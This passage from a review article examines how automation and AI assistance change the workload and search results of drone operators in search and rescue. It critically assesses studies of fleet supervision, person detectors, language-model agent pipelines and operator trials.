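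The pilots also changed how they worked. With five drones, one pilot rerouted aircraft by hand to finish the smaller buildings first, but with 15, the same pilot stopped trying to improve the plan and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. Another placed waypoints before takeoff to prevent a jam later, and a third repeatedly ran through a mental checklist of spacing, progress, warning sounds and batteries. Most of the professionals thought five drones realistic for real flights, and one said "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it."

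### Seventy-six drones and hardly any change

Delivery pilots already supervise larger fleets. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six pilots from the drone delivery company Wing on the company's own simulator and screens. In a first one-hour session, three pilots had an average of 27 drones in the air and the other three had 31. In a second session the same day, all six had about 76. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and could pause deliveries if either became a danger, while the drones did everything else themselves.

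The researchers estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using sensors for heartbeat, breathing, eye movements, voice and forearm muscles. They treat 20 to 59 as normal and 60 or more as overload. More than doubling the fleet, to 76 drones, made no measurable difference to average workload, which was 29.2, compared with 28.5 and 29.4 in the two versions of the first session.

That surprised even the researchers' own model, so to speak: it had predicted overload throughout. They had assumed that workload grows with the logarithm of the number of drones, because people scan a group more efficiently than they would scan its members one by one:

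w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here a is the workload of monitoring one drone, n is the number of drones and r sets how fast the workload grows. The formula uses an r of 0.5, based partly on Adams's field work in OFFSET, a robot swarm program run by the US defense research agency DARPA. With this formula, going from 30 drones to 76 raises the workload by about 17 percent. If each drone added the same amount, the workload would be two and a half times as high. With aircraft encounters and bad weather included, the predicted averages were 78 and 92, about three times what the sensors indicated.

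The evidence is too weak to support Adams and colleagues' conclusion that the results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. All six pilots had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice that could have hidden an effect of fleet size. Many said the start of the first session felt harder because they did not know what to expect. The pilots' own ratings were lower with 76 drones, but they were already close to the bottom of the scale, where a small difference is hard to see.

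Another possible reason fleet size mattered so little is that the pilots' main job was to watch for crewed aircraft, and adding delivery drones did not give them more crewed aircraft to watch. Eye tracking showed that when the pilots looked at one of their four displays, it was the air traffic display 67 percent of the time and the display of their own drones 29 percent. In the building inspection, by contrast, GPS failures became more likely as the fleet grew, and each failure could need a pilot.

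Pilots could still miss things when their workload was low. About two minutes into the last part of each session, the researchers changed the text of the weather report to describe conditions that called for pausing deliveries. A few pilots still had not paused them when the researchers questioned them later, probably because they had not seen the change. The situation awareness questions were also fairly easy. The right answer to two of the three was usually "no," and for the third, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display when none posed a threat.

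The study gives a rescue service good evidence that one person can look after dozens of drones that solve their own problems and send back nothing to look at. The finding may not apply to search drones, because they send back pictures.

### What a vibrating vest adds

Operators may also find it harder to monitor a drone than a ground vehicle, because danger can come from above and below. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 students and research staff monitor one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone. After about ten seconds, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles closed in. The participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

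Each person did this with camera views alone, with a vibrating vest alone and with both. The vest had 40 small motors. Vibrations on the back showed the horizontal direction of a hazard, and in the drone trials, vibrations on the chest or abdomen meant it was above or below.

Participants rated their workload at 4.6 to 4.8 for the car and 5.4 to 5.8 for the drone on a weighted NASA-TLX, shown here out of 10. They also felt less aware of the situation with the drone. But the drone had more possible hazard positions (14, compared with 8 for the car) and more complicated vest signals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flying.

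Adding the vest to the cameras raised the average awareness score in the drone trials from 16.0 to 21.5 without significantly changing workload. This fits Wickens's multiple resource theory, since the vest leaves the eyes free. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest change in workload. The awareness scores should also be read cautiously, because participants scored just as high with the vest alone and the screens switched off.

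The questionnaire's scoring helps explain this. It adds how well people feel they understand the situation to how much attention they have available, then subtracts how demanding the situation feels. When the screens went dark in the drone trials, the task felt simpler, which accounts for about 60 percent of the gain. Wang and colleagues do not report how often people named the right hazards, which would have shown whether they really knew more. The vest also had perfect information from the simulator. On a mountain, a similar vest might help by warning an operator who is watching the thermal picture that a helicopter is approaching, if something on the drone can detect the helicopter.

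### One drone, one person and three levels of automation

The studies above used automation to give one person more vehicles or more information. The University of Colorado Boulder's SAFARI project (Search Autonomy For Aerial Robotic Intelligence) aimed instead to let one person with little piloting skill direct a search that might otherwise take a crew of three.

In the summer of 2025, Hunter Ray's team tested the software on 34 people, half of whom had never operated a drone, according to Aerospace America. In the scenario, a military airplane had collided with another plane and scattered radioactive debris over the campus. Each participant had 40 minutes to find six orange traffic cones, which represented the debris, using a real drone and a tablet. They also had to keep clear of imaginary medical helicopters, do tasks meant to distract them from the camera, and listen to radio messages,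 some with clues, from pretend ground teams.

The participants could use three levels of automation:

- **Reward map:** The user marks a few places to visit or avoid. The software works out what they have in common, such as trails far from buildings and without tree cover, and estimates how interesting the rest of the area is. It then plans a flight and can update the map when new information comes in.
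- **Waypoints:** The user picks a few points, and the software finds the best route between them, for example along a network of trails.
- **Joystick:** The user flies the drone directly, usually to stop and look at something.

People who used the reward map found more cones, had significantly better situation awareness and thought the operation was less complex. Participants also liked being able to change levels, which Ray compares to turning cruise control on and off. Darren Keralla, who has flown on about 75 real missions, located all the cones in the test and said the automation left more attention for "the bigger picture."

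These results are promising, especially because the team counted finds as well as asking people how they felt. But the team does not seem to have published the numbers. Ray planned to submit a paper by January 2026, and without it readers can't tell whether the map users found one more cone or four. It also matters whether the researchers assigned people to the map or let them choose it, because if people chose, the better searchers may have preferred the map.

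SAFARI planned routes but did not interpret images, so participants had to spot the cones themselves. They may have found more cones because better routes put the camera over the right places sooner, or because they had more attention left for the images. The second explanation would fit the earlier simulator experiment in which pilots with an autopilot spotted far more bunkers. Either way, the trial is evidence for automating the flying, but it did not test whether alerts from software that detects people help.

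A reward map adds some work, because the operator has to tell the software what matters and check that it has interpreted the input correctly. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) examined this step with a related program and ten public safety experts. The experts planned a search for an overdue backpacker across 39 square kilometers of mountains, but no drone flew. One expert entered six points on the map and another entered 190. A third expert revised the inputs 17 times and still considered starting over.

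The program took less than two seconds on average to turn the inputs into a map. To test whether it had interpreted them correctly, the researchers showed the experts pairs of routes and asked which was better, with "unsure" as a third option. The program's answers matched theirs 57 percent of the time, which is better than chance but leaves plenty for an operator to correct. The experts rated the program as easy to use, and one liked being "more of a searcher than a pilot," but they rated their own confidence in using it lowest.

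### Taking over and handing back

Switching between levels of automation is itself demanding. Xu and colleagues describe two common problems. An operator who has only been watching may be slow to take over because they have lost track of what is happening, which researchers call being out of the loop. In a mode error, the operator is wrong about which mode the drone is in, and it does something they didn't expect. For example, an operator might push the joystick to stop over a warm spot while the autopilot is still flying the next lane.

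An early version of their design zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected, turned the map to match and followed the drone. Pilots could take control faster but lost sight of the rest of the fleet. The final version zooms more gently, marks the selected drone and lets a pilot steer only one at a time. The others continue on autopilot, and hold position or return home if they run into trouble. In the inspection task, one pilot described taking over only when the autopilot was stuck. After a GPS failure, the pilot flew the drone into the open by hand and then switched the automatic mission back on.

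Such exceptions make up much of the operator's remaining work when the flying is automatic. They tend to be short but require several decisions in a row. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a simulated rescue, where an operator has a drone and a ground robot, and debris blocks the ground robot's path to a survivor. The operator backs the robot up with the joystick, decides that calling in the drone would take too long, and chooses another route. After judging the height and stability of the debris through the camera, the operator steers slowly around it. This is a demonstration rather than an experiment, but it shows why a one-minute interaction time can be optimistic.

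The other remaining job is looking at the pictures, and the fan-out estimate for it is much lower than for flying. Suppose a drone can fly lanes for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of attention. For flying alone, the fan-out is 21. But at the recommended height and the slowest recommended speed, a spot on the ground stays on the screen for only 30 seconds. Suppose a careful look over the whole picture takes 10 seconds. A sleeping hiker who enters the picture just after one look has begun may go unseen until the next, so the first look, the gap and the second look must all fit into those 30 seconds. That leaves a gap of 10 seconds, enough to look over the picture from one other drone, so the fan-out is 2. At 3 meters per second, the spot stays on the screen for only 20 seconds, which leaves no gap, and one drone takes up the operator's whole attention.

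The crew can record the video and review it later, but ten drones flying for an hour still produce ten hours of video, and the hiker has to wait while the crew goes through it.

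## How software turns drone images into conclusions

Software can search ten hours of video without tiring, and it can also interpret some of what it finds. A red pin marked "high risk" on the operator's map comes from a chain of programs, each working mostly from the previous one's output. *AI-Enhanced Rescue Drone with Multi-Modal Vision and Cognitive Agentic Architecture* (Gaitan, Batinas and Ursu, 2025) describes a prototype that covers the whole chain, from a home-built drone to a recommendation on the operator's screen. The prototype's stated purpose is to reduce the operator's cognitive load.

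### From the picture to a box

First, a camera turns light or heat into a grid of pixels. This step fails when branches, darkness, blur or distance make the missing person hard to see in the image. The prototype has a small color camera but no thermal camera yet, and it sends its video by Wi-Fi to a computer on the ground.

The picture then goes to a person detector, in this case YOLO11, part of the widely used "You Only Look Once" family. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "walking" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector first resizes the picture to a standard size. Then, in a single pass, it calculates for thousands of positions where the edges of an object would be and how closely the pixels resemble each kind of object in its training images. Where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score. It then discards every box that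 scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.45, a hiker who scores 0.44 does not appear in the output. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

The score only ranks detections within one detector, though it looks like a probability. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, found that the best thresholds for three detectors on the same mountain images were 0.45, 0.65 and 0.99, so a score of 0.9 would be well above the first detector's threshold but below the third's. Thresholds also don't transfer well between places. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, set the threshold of a small YOLO11 model at one location to allow a fixed number of false alarms. At new locations, the model produced 1.7 to 3.4 times that number.

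Shrinking a drone image before analysis can cause a detector to miss a person. Venkat and Anjali filmed someone in red walking on pale gravel, from 117 meters up, in video 3,840 pixels wide. When they shrank each frame to 640 pixels wide, the walker was among the detector's top 16 detections 2 percent of the time. At 1,280 pixels, this rose to 89 percent. Cutting the frame into 24 full-resolution tiles gave 92 percent but required running the detector 24 times per frame instead of once. From 9 meters up, tiling had the lowest rate, 4 percent, so a crew that changes height may also need to change the detector's settings.

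Labels also lose information. In the prototype, the label "sit" covers people who are sitting, lying down or collapsed, so none of the later programs can distinguish a hiker eating lunch from an unconscious one.

### How many people detectors find

A detector's recall is the share of the people in the images that it finds, and its precision is the share of its detections that are correct. The prototype's detector had a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 40 percent, so nearly all of its detections were correct, but it missed most of the people in the images.

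Gaitan and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off and attribute the weak overall figures mainly to partly hidden people. The detector did very badly on people who were half hidden, with an average precision (a score that combines precision and recall over all thresholds) of 0.026 out of 1. But it also correctly identified only 48 percent of standing people, 40 percent of those sitting or lying down and 39 percent of those walking. The threshold may explain much of this. The "sit" label had an average precision of 0.905, which is possible only if some lower threshold finds at least nine in ten of the people with that label.

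Recall also depends heavily on the images and on how researchers test the detector:

| Images | People found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rescue scenes, clear daylight | 88–89% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| Mountain searches, clear daylight, standard test images | 75–79% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| Mountain searches, locations new to the detector | 45%, with 0.87 false alarms per image | Venkat and Anjali |
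| Thermal images, recordings new to the detector | 54.5%, with 0.14 false alarms per image | Venkat and Anjali |
| Mountain searches with heavy simulated smoke | 15–41% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| Simulated dusk | 0% | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |
| Real night images of city streets | 2 of 759 people | Vinaykumar and Kamasani |

The two daylight results for mountain searches come from the same image collection, HERIDAL. They differ partly because Venkat and Anjali shrank the images to 800 pixels wide, while Vinaykumar and Kamasani cut them into full-resolution tiles. Another reason is that Venkat and Anjali tested only on locations absent from the training images, which is closer to a real search and can change the result a great deal. In an exploratory test on thermal images, one of their early detectors found 33 percent of people when training and test images came from the same recordings,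 but 12 percent when they came from different ones. The prototype's 40 percent comes from a random split of 5,773 images, so it may overstate how well the prototype would do in a new place.

Tree cover is a problem even for detectors that do well on standard images. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy took a detector with 84 percent recall on the HERIDAL image set and ran it on 18,759 frames from a real search. It produced no useful leads, missed members of the search team and labeled bushes and rocks as people. A newer YOLO model also failed on images published in 2026 from a police search over forest, and fewer than 4 in 100 of the spots that color-anomaly software flagged were correct.

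A different technique did much better in field experiments from 2021. A drone found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees by combining thermal images from many positions along its path, which blurs out the leaves. It flew at 35 meters and 1 meter per second, and covered about 6 hectares in eight flights. The method works only if people keep still and are warmer than their surroundings. The experiments did not test it in warm conditions, and none of the results above show how much recall falls over warm ground.

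Posture and clothing can matter as much as height. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person in earth-toned clothes lying in the open, sitting by a tree, and half under branches, from 60 to 117 meters up. Even the best version of the detector included this person among its 16 best guesses at most 7.5 percent of the time. Many searches are for a motionless person in dull clothing. When the person wore a bright vest, the detection rate reached 100 percent from 90 meters up and 95 percent from 60 meters, but no more than a third from 117 meters. These percentages are rough because they come from short clips filmed at one site.

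**Darkness** affects both the camera and the detector. Vinaykumar and Kamasani darkened daylight images in three steps. At the mildest step, which left a third of the light, one detector still found 45 percent of the people in the mountain images and another found none, so the people were still visible in the images. At the darkest step, which left about a twentieth of the light, all three detectors found nobody. The real night images support this, though the detector had not been trained on city streets, which probably accounts for some of the misses.

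### From boxes to a pin on the map

A detector works on one frame at a time. At two frames per second, a rock that looks like a person and stays in view for 12 to 30 seconds can produce 24 to 60 detections. Venkat and Anjali's best configuration produced 0.64 false detections per frame, or about 77 per minute at that rate. The next step groups repeated detections and gives each group a position, so the operator gets one map pin instead of dozens of boxes.

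Repeated frames also give the detector more chances to find the hiker, but frames taken seconds apart are almost the same picture, so whatever hides the hiker in one usually hides them in the next. The chance of missing the hiker in all 24 frames is therefore higher than if the frames were independent, when a 45 percent chance of detection in each would make it less than one in a million.

To place a detection on the map, the prototype uses the drone's height h and the angle θ between straight down and the line to the person:

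distance = h × tan θ

In an example from Gaitan and colleagues, a drone 27 meters up detects someone at an angle of 25 degrees from straight down, so the person is 27 × tan 25° = 12.6 meters away along the ground. The drone's compass gives a direction of 30 degrees east of north, which puts the person about 11 meters north and 6 meters east of the drone.

They estimate the error at about 1 meter from a height of 120 meters. This is optimistic, because the drone's GPS receiver is accurate only to about 2.5 meters. The formula also assumes level ground. If the person in the example were 10 meters lower than the ground below the drone, the pin would be almost 5 meters off. Searchers on foot could cope with that in a meadow, but in steep terrain the pin might be at the top of a cliff and the person at the bottom.

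Grouping can also merge detections that should stay separate. In one test, the prototype had a record of three people at one location, then detected five people at the same coordinates 15 minutes later. It updated the old record instead of sending a new alert. This spares the operator a repeated message, but if the first group needed no help and the newcomers included someone injured, the operator might not be alerted. None of the tests covered that case.

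### What the language model adds

In the prototype, a group of "agents" then interprets the detections. These are programs with one task each, built around Gemma 3n, a language model small enough to run on a laptop:

- The **perception agent** puts the detections and the drone's readings into a standard format.
- The **memory agent** stores maps, rules and earlier events.
- The **reasoning agent** combines the two into a statement, such as that a person is inside a hazardous zone.
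- The **risk assessment agent** compares the statement with a set of rules and gives a score from 1 to 10.
- The **recommendation agent** looks up the response for that score.
- The **orchestrator** checks whether all the results fit together and can send one back for correction.

For three people on a marked trail, the system gave a risk score of 1, put green pins on the map and recommended continuing the mission. In a second test, a person had been sitting for more than two minutes in a dangerous area away from the trails. The researchers planted an error by making the risk assessment agent return a score of 1. The orchestrator detected that this score did not fit the description and triggered a new assessment. The operator's map then showed a red pin with a detailed report.

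A full cycle took 11 to 18 seconds, including about 4 extra seconds when the orchestrator triggered a correction. At the 2 to 5 meters per second that Nilsen recommends, a drone flies 22 to 90 meters in that time. The detector's boxes show up immediately, but the spot may have left the screen before the risk score appears. Gaitan and colleagues propose starting a new cycle every second to keep the information current, so up to 18 cycles would run at once.

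In all these tests, the agents worked on synthetic text records that the researchers wrote in the format of the detector's output. No rescue personnel took part, and the researchers did not measure anyone's workload. The tests show that the agents can pass information along and correct a planted mistake, but they did not test the claim that the system makes an operator's job easier.

### Why a consistency check cannot find a missing person

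The orchestrator caught the planted error because it had two contradictory statements about the same person, which it could compare without seeing the image. One was that the person was motionless in a dangerous place, and the other was that there was no danger.

If the detector never reports a hiker, the system has no record, position or risk score for them. An empty list of detections is consistent with a recommendation to continue the mission. The memory agent can't help either, because its maps and rules don't show who is on the mountain that day. If the detector had found the hiker once and then lost them, a check could at least flag that a known person had disappeared.

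The same limit applies to any chain in which later steps only process what the detector passes on:

people reported = people present × detector's recall × share that later steps keep

The last factor can't be greater than 1. If ten people are in view and recall is 40 percent, the detector reports about four of them to the agents, and even flawless reasoning can't recover the six missed detections.

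The check also misses errors that are consistent with each other. If the detector labels an injured man "standing" and the risk assessment agent then gives him a low score, the orchestrator finds no contradiction.

A second model can find some of the people a detector misses by rechecking parts of the image. Venkat and Anjali took the detector's 16 best guesses from each image, as small cutouts, and had a second model score them again. This model is smaller than the detector but only has to judge the cutouts. In a real search, it would run on a computer on the ground. Recall rose from 45 to 54 percent because the second model recognized people whom the detector had scored too low. The cutouts contained only 71 percent of the people, so no model on the ground could have exceeded 71 percent recall without seeing the rest of the image.

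### Models that look at the picture themselves

A vision-language model (VLM) can answer questions about a whole image without needing a detector. In a field test with smoke, hazard cones and mannequins, *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) used a VLM to check whether each drone image showed victims, fire or other hazards.

*DisasterBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such models on multiple-choice questions about real disaster images from low-flying drones. GPT-5 answered 85 percent correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84 percent. They scored 93 and 94 percent on recognizing what was happening, but only 67 and 59 percent on assessing risk before a disaster. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

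The overall scores probably overstate how good the two models are. Zhang and colleagues used strong models, including these two, to check the test questions and kept those on which the models agreed. Some answers were easy to guess from the wording. The researchers' own small model got 73 percent right with the images and 58 percent without them. The models also chose their answers from a list, which is easier than noticing a person beside the river unprompted.

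Free-form descriptions can include invented details, which researchers call hallucinations. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (Basak, De and Desarkar, 2026) uses 1,232 machine-written captions of aerial images in which people had marked every unsupported word. About half of the captions (627) contained at least one such word. Most of these words named objects, such as "truck" for what was really a car, but some described invented actions or properties. The captions come from a 2025 dataset, so current models may invent less.

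Software can find many of these errors. Answering "no errors" every time would score 43 out of 100, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 70 and a model the researchers trained for the job scored 79. But when a caption contained several errors, the trained model found all of them only 40 percent of the time.

This kind of check covers only the words in the caption. The caption "a rocky slope with scattered trees" would pass even if a hiker were lying between two of the trees. Omissions are therefore harder to measure than invented details, and the figures above do not count them.

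### Four kinds of output

Products that fit the description "AI for search and rescue" can leave the operator with very different work:

| Output | What the software has done | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Marked image | Drawn boxes around possible people | Judging each box, searching the rest of the picture, deciding what is urgent and what to do |
| Filtered map | Grouped the detections, placed them and perhaps ranked them | Checking the image behind each pin, choosing where to go first, keeping track of ground without pins |
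| Written summary | Selected facts and put them into sentences | Checking the sentences against the images, noticing what is missing, deciding what to do |
| Recommendation | Proposed an action | Judging whether the action and the reasons for it are right, then accepting, changing or rejecting it |

When the software draws boxes on an image, the operator still sees the whole image, so they can often dismiss a boxed tree stump at a glance and may spot a person outside the boxes. When the software shows only pins on a map, the operator has to open a pin to see the image, and there may be no image to open where the software found nobody.

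Checking a written summary against the images can take longer than reading it. *DisasterAgent* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a vision-language model naming the wrong type of disaster in a report that gives the reader no way to trace the mistake. The paper's own system compares images from before and after a disaster and links its statements to marked areas in those images. With similar links, a rescue team could check a statement such as "one person near the stream" without going through the whole flight, but the links wouldn't help with a person the summary leaves out.

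Recommendations differ in how much of the reasoning the operator can see. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model summarizes the mission and offers guidance, while a human operations chief gives the final command. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a complete plan for several drones. The operator gets a short summary, the reasoning behind the plan and the code that would fly the drones, and must confirm the plan before it runs.

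Ji and colleagues argue that this removes the risk of the language model introducing errors while the drones carry out the plan. It ensures that the drones run the code the operator approved. But the plan may send them to the wrong building if the model that interpreted the video missed a survivor, and the operator would have to look at the video to discover the mistake.

The prototype by Gaitan and colleagues shows all four outputs on one screen: video with boxes, a map with colored pins, a written report and a recommended response. How much searching the operator still has to do therefore depends on which outputs they watch.

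## What operator studies have found when AI help is added

Gaitan and colleagues did not test their prototype with operators. Other researchers have tested similar AI help, usually in a simulator with 7 to 13 participants. Most participants rated the work as easier with the help. There is much less evidence that it helped them find more people, because some studies did not count the people found and others compared the help with an unusually laborious way of working.

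### Changing what the map shows

A drone operator looks back and forth between the camera picture and a map. In a military operation many units share one map, and most of what they add to it is irrelevant to any one operator. *GiCoMAF* (Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad, 2020), named after the map filter it presents, cites an American helicopter attack on trucks in Afghanistan that killed 23 civilians in 2010. Drone operators had not reported that civilians were in the trucks, and Army officials blamed information overload.

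Most such maps let an operator hide a whole layer of items, including the useful ones, whereas the filter evaluates each item separately. Its training data came from 13 professional military drone operators, who carried out a simulated 12-minute mission in support of a ground battalion. The simulation paused 88 times in total. At each pause, the operator rated items on the map, from disturbing to very important, and outlined the current area of interest. Machine-learning models then learned to predict the ratings and the area from the state of the mission. The filter can hide a neutral item inside the area of interest, where it adds clutter, but keep it visible outside the area, where it may become important later.

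The models learned what operators wanted to see, which may differ from what they needed. Zak and colleagues warn that automatic filtering can reduce situation awareness, especially of the items it hides. A related paper, *Towards enhancement of unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) operators' situation awareness*, examines how often the filtered map should change, since frequent changes could also tire operators. A later article, *Facilitating the Work of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operators Using Artificial Intelligence* (Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad, 2023), presents the filter as a way to reduce cognitive workload. For a rescue service, the benefit would be limited to the map. The filter does not interpret the camera picture, so the operator still has to find the hiker in it. A filter trained on data from soldiers in a city would also need new training for a mountain.

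Adding information can also help an operator decide where to look. Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues (2024), in *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue*, tested a heatmap that colored in the search coordinators' rings around a missing person's last known position, darker where the person was more likely to be found. Ten professionals from the Swedish police, sea rescue and other services took part. They averaged 10.6 years of rescue experience, and nine were trained drone pilots. Each supervised a simulated group of drones over a video call in two missions of about ten minutes, one with the heatmap and one without.

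Ahlskog and colleagues report lower cognitive load and more trust with the heatmap in their summary, but their results are less clear. They describe the heatmap mission as slightly more mentally demanding than the other in one passage and slightly less in the next. The highest individual workload score fell from 80.8 to 62.5, but this could reflect a single person, and the lowest score hardly changed. They report no significance test for workload.

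The study tested trust with 12 statements, and ratings differed significantly for one of them (p = 0.015). If the heatmap had no effect, 12 independent tests at the 5 percent threshold would still produce at least one significant result 46 percent of the time. The statements come from one questionnaire, so they are not independent, and the true figure is probably lower. Even so, the standard correction for 12 tests would require a p-value below about 0.004.

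The professionals answered 54 percent of the SAGAT questions correctly. Ahlskog and colleagues do not compare scores with and without the heatmap. Some questions, such as one about the color of the latest message, tested memory of the screen more than knowledge of the search. Only two of the ten professionals could say how many drones were over the heatmap. Participants were supposed to watch until they found the missing person, but Ahlskog and colleagues do not report how many found the person or how long it took.

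The operators said that messages arrived too often, and one wanted warnings to stay in a list until dismissed. Another wanted to stop a drone over a possible sighting, which the system did not allow. A third would have started the search in the most likely area. The drones flew the same parallel lanes whatever the heatmap showed, so the heatmap could change only where the operator paid attention.

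### Giving orders in ordinary language

The largest reported drop in workload comes from Ji and colleagues. In their system, a language model writes a plan for several drones, and the operator is asked to confirm it. The ten operators in the study were three experts, three novices and four in between. Each completed ten simulated disaster scenes with each of four methods, for 400 trials in total. One drone mapped obstacles, another searched for survivors' body heat and a third relayed the radio signal. A mission failed if a drone hit something, flew into a zone of strong wind or lost its link.

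| Average result | Writing code by hand | Unadapted language model | Adapted system, no human review | Adapted system with human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| NASA-TLX score | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The workload score fell from 71.2 to 28.3 with the full system, a drop of 42.9 points, or 60 percent. Ji and colleagues incorrectly report the reduction as 42.9 percent.

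In the study's "manual" condition, operators had to write, debug and run a Python program that coordinated all three drones. Rescue crews instead draw a route on a tablet or choose a ready-made flight pattern. The study therefore shows that describing a mission in words is much easier than programming it, but not how much easier the system would be than the controls crews already have.

The unadapted language model, Qwen-14B-Chat, also spared operators the programming and cut mission time by more than two thirds. But their workload score was only 2.7 points lower, perhaps because 89 percent of the missions failed. The model dates from 2023, and current models write far better code, so the 11 percent success rate is out of date.

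Operators found about the same number of survivors with the full system as with hand-written code. Each scene had one to five survivors. If the average was three, operators had about 300 to find with each method, and the difference between 93.1 and 94.8 percent is about five people. The difference in completed missions, 94 compared with 87 out of 100, could also be due to chance. Even if all the trials were independent, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 9 percent of the time. The survivors were heat sources in a simulator, so no one had to distinguish people from other warm objects, such as rocks.

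Human review made a much bigger difference. When operators could check the plan and ask for changes, the share of survivors found rose from 79.8 to 94.8 percent, and missions took only 76 seconds longer. The operators helped because they had information the language model lacked. Half of the failures without review came from wind zones that appeared after the mission had begun. An operator who had received a weather alert could, for example, tell the system to avoid the northwest quadrant, and it would make a new plan.

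It is unclear whether this review raised or lowered their workload. In the paper's table, the workload score is 42.8 without review and 28.3 with it, but in the text the two scores are reversed. Either version could be true. Checking a plan is extra work, which would raise the score with review. But someone who watches 38 missions out of 100 fail may feel frustrated and rate their own performance as poor, which would raise the score without review. The paper's conclusion agrees with the table. If the text is correct, the full system's score was 28.4 points, or 40 percent, lower than the score for writing code.

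Ji and colleagues also do not report the order in which operators used the four methods. The study used all ten scenes with every method, so operators who had already flown a scene may have remembered where the survivors were.

### Advice while the mission is running

In the system by Saha and colleagues, a vision-language model explained what was happening during a mission and suggested what to do. Seven people monitored a simulated drone mission to assess casualties for about five minutes, both with and without this assistant. Without it, they had a standard map display and a terminal window with plain text from the software.

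Afterward, the seven participants rated their workload from 1 to 5 on three of the six NASA-TLX scales. With the assistant, average mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43, effort from 2.43 to 1.43 and frustration from 2.86 to 1.86, a drop of about one point on each scale. Even without help, the average ratings were in the lower half of the scale, so the task was already fairly easy.

The participants knew which version contained the new assistant, which may have influenced their ratings. Saha and colleagues left out time pressure because they considered it the same in both versions, but reading the assistant's messages could have added to it.

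Participants also gave the assistant 4.64 out of 5 for trust, based on how reliable and predictable it seemed. Five minutes is a short time to judge reliability, and the paper does not report how often the assistant's advice was correct, or whether participants made better decisions or overlooked fewer casualties. Saha and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary and do not claim statistical significance. The results are a reason to run a larger trial, but they don't show that the assistant improves a search.

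Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, measured the outcome of the search. Thirteen people from Oklahoma State University played a computer game in which they moved through rooms on a grid, collected keys, avoided fire and rescued victims. The victims looked like the letter T, and slightly lopsided Ts served as decoys. Each person played three rounds of up to 15 minutes or 1,000 moves. In two rounds, players could press a key to get advice from a language model in a chat window.

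The victims' health declined during the game, and players normally could not see it. Players earned 10 points for picking up a healthy victim, but lost 10 for a decoy and 20 for a dead victim. Pressing the key for advice also showed the victims' health for five seconds. The language model always had the health data, along with a list of which victims the player could reach and which of those would still be alive on arrival.

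With the advice, players scored 267 more points on average and saved about two more victims per 100 moves, but the total number of victims saved did not change significantly. Players probably gained much of the extra score by leaving decoys and dead victims alone.

With only thirteen players, the study could not show whether the assistant increased or decreased the number of victims saved. The estimated effect was an increase of about 3.5 percent, but the reported uncertainty ranges from a 31 percent decrease to a 55 percent increase.

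If players saved about as many victims but more per move, they must have made fewer moves, presumably because they stopped to ask for advice and read it. These pauses used up time in the game but did not harm the victims, whose health fell with each move rather than each second. In a real rescue, an injured hiker would keep getting colder during such pauses.

Eye tracking showed that the players spent more time looking at the chat window and less at the game when the advice was available. Their pupil size also varied more, which Oveisi and Manjunatha interpret as a sign of higher cognitive load or arousal. Another explanation is that the players' eyes were moving between areas of different brightness. The players did not rate their workload, so the pupil data cannot be compared with questionnaire results.

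When they had the advice, "experts" in the study looked at the game more than "novices" did. Oveisi and Manjunatha conclude that the experts were checking the advice against the scene, but these players may instead have been searching for the next door. Players also didn't need rescue experience to count as experts. The researchers sorted them with two laboratory tests, one of tracking moving objects and one of finding a T among similar shapes, which closely resembles the game. The results may reflect how people with good visual attention behave, but they don't show how experienced rescuers would.

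The assistant's access to hidden information is a more serious problem for applying the result to drones. Players with the assistant received both advice and information about the victims' health, so a simple health display might have helped them just as much. A real assistant would have to work out a person's condition from the image. Oveisi and Manjunatha did not give players deliberately wrong advice, leaving that to a later study.

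*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* describes an assistant that suggests what an operator of several drones should do next, such as changing a drone's height for better coverage. To work out which suggestions would help, the researchers recorded a few people running simulated searches, generated many variations on what they did, and trained a model to predict the long-term result of each action. They report that operators performed significantly better with the advice than without it.

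In an early version, the advice and the drones' alerts appeared in separate tabs. Operators felt pressured to respond to the alerts and often missed important advice. The researchers then put both kinds of message in one list, in different colors. The simulation's person detector sometimes mistook rocks and branches for people and missed victims, so the operators had realistic errors to deal with. The Swedish professionals complained of too many messages in a system with far less to interpret than this one.

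### Similar gains from a better display

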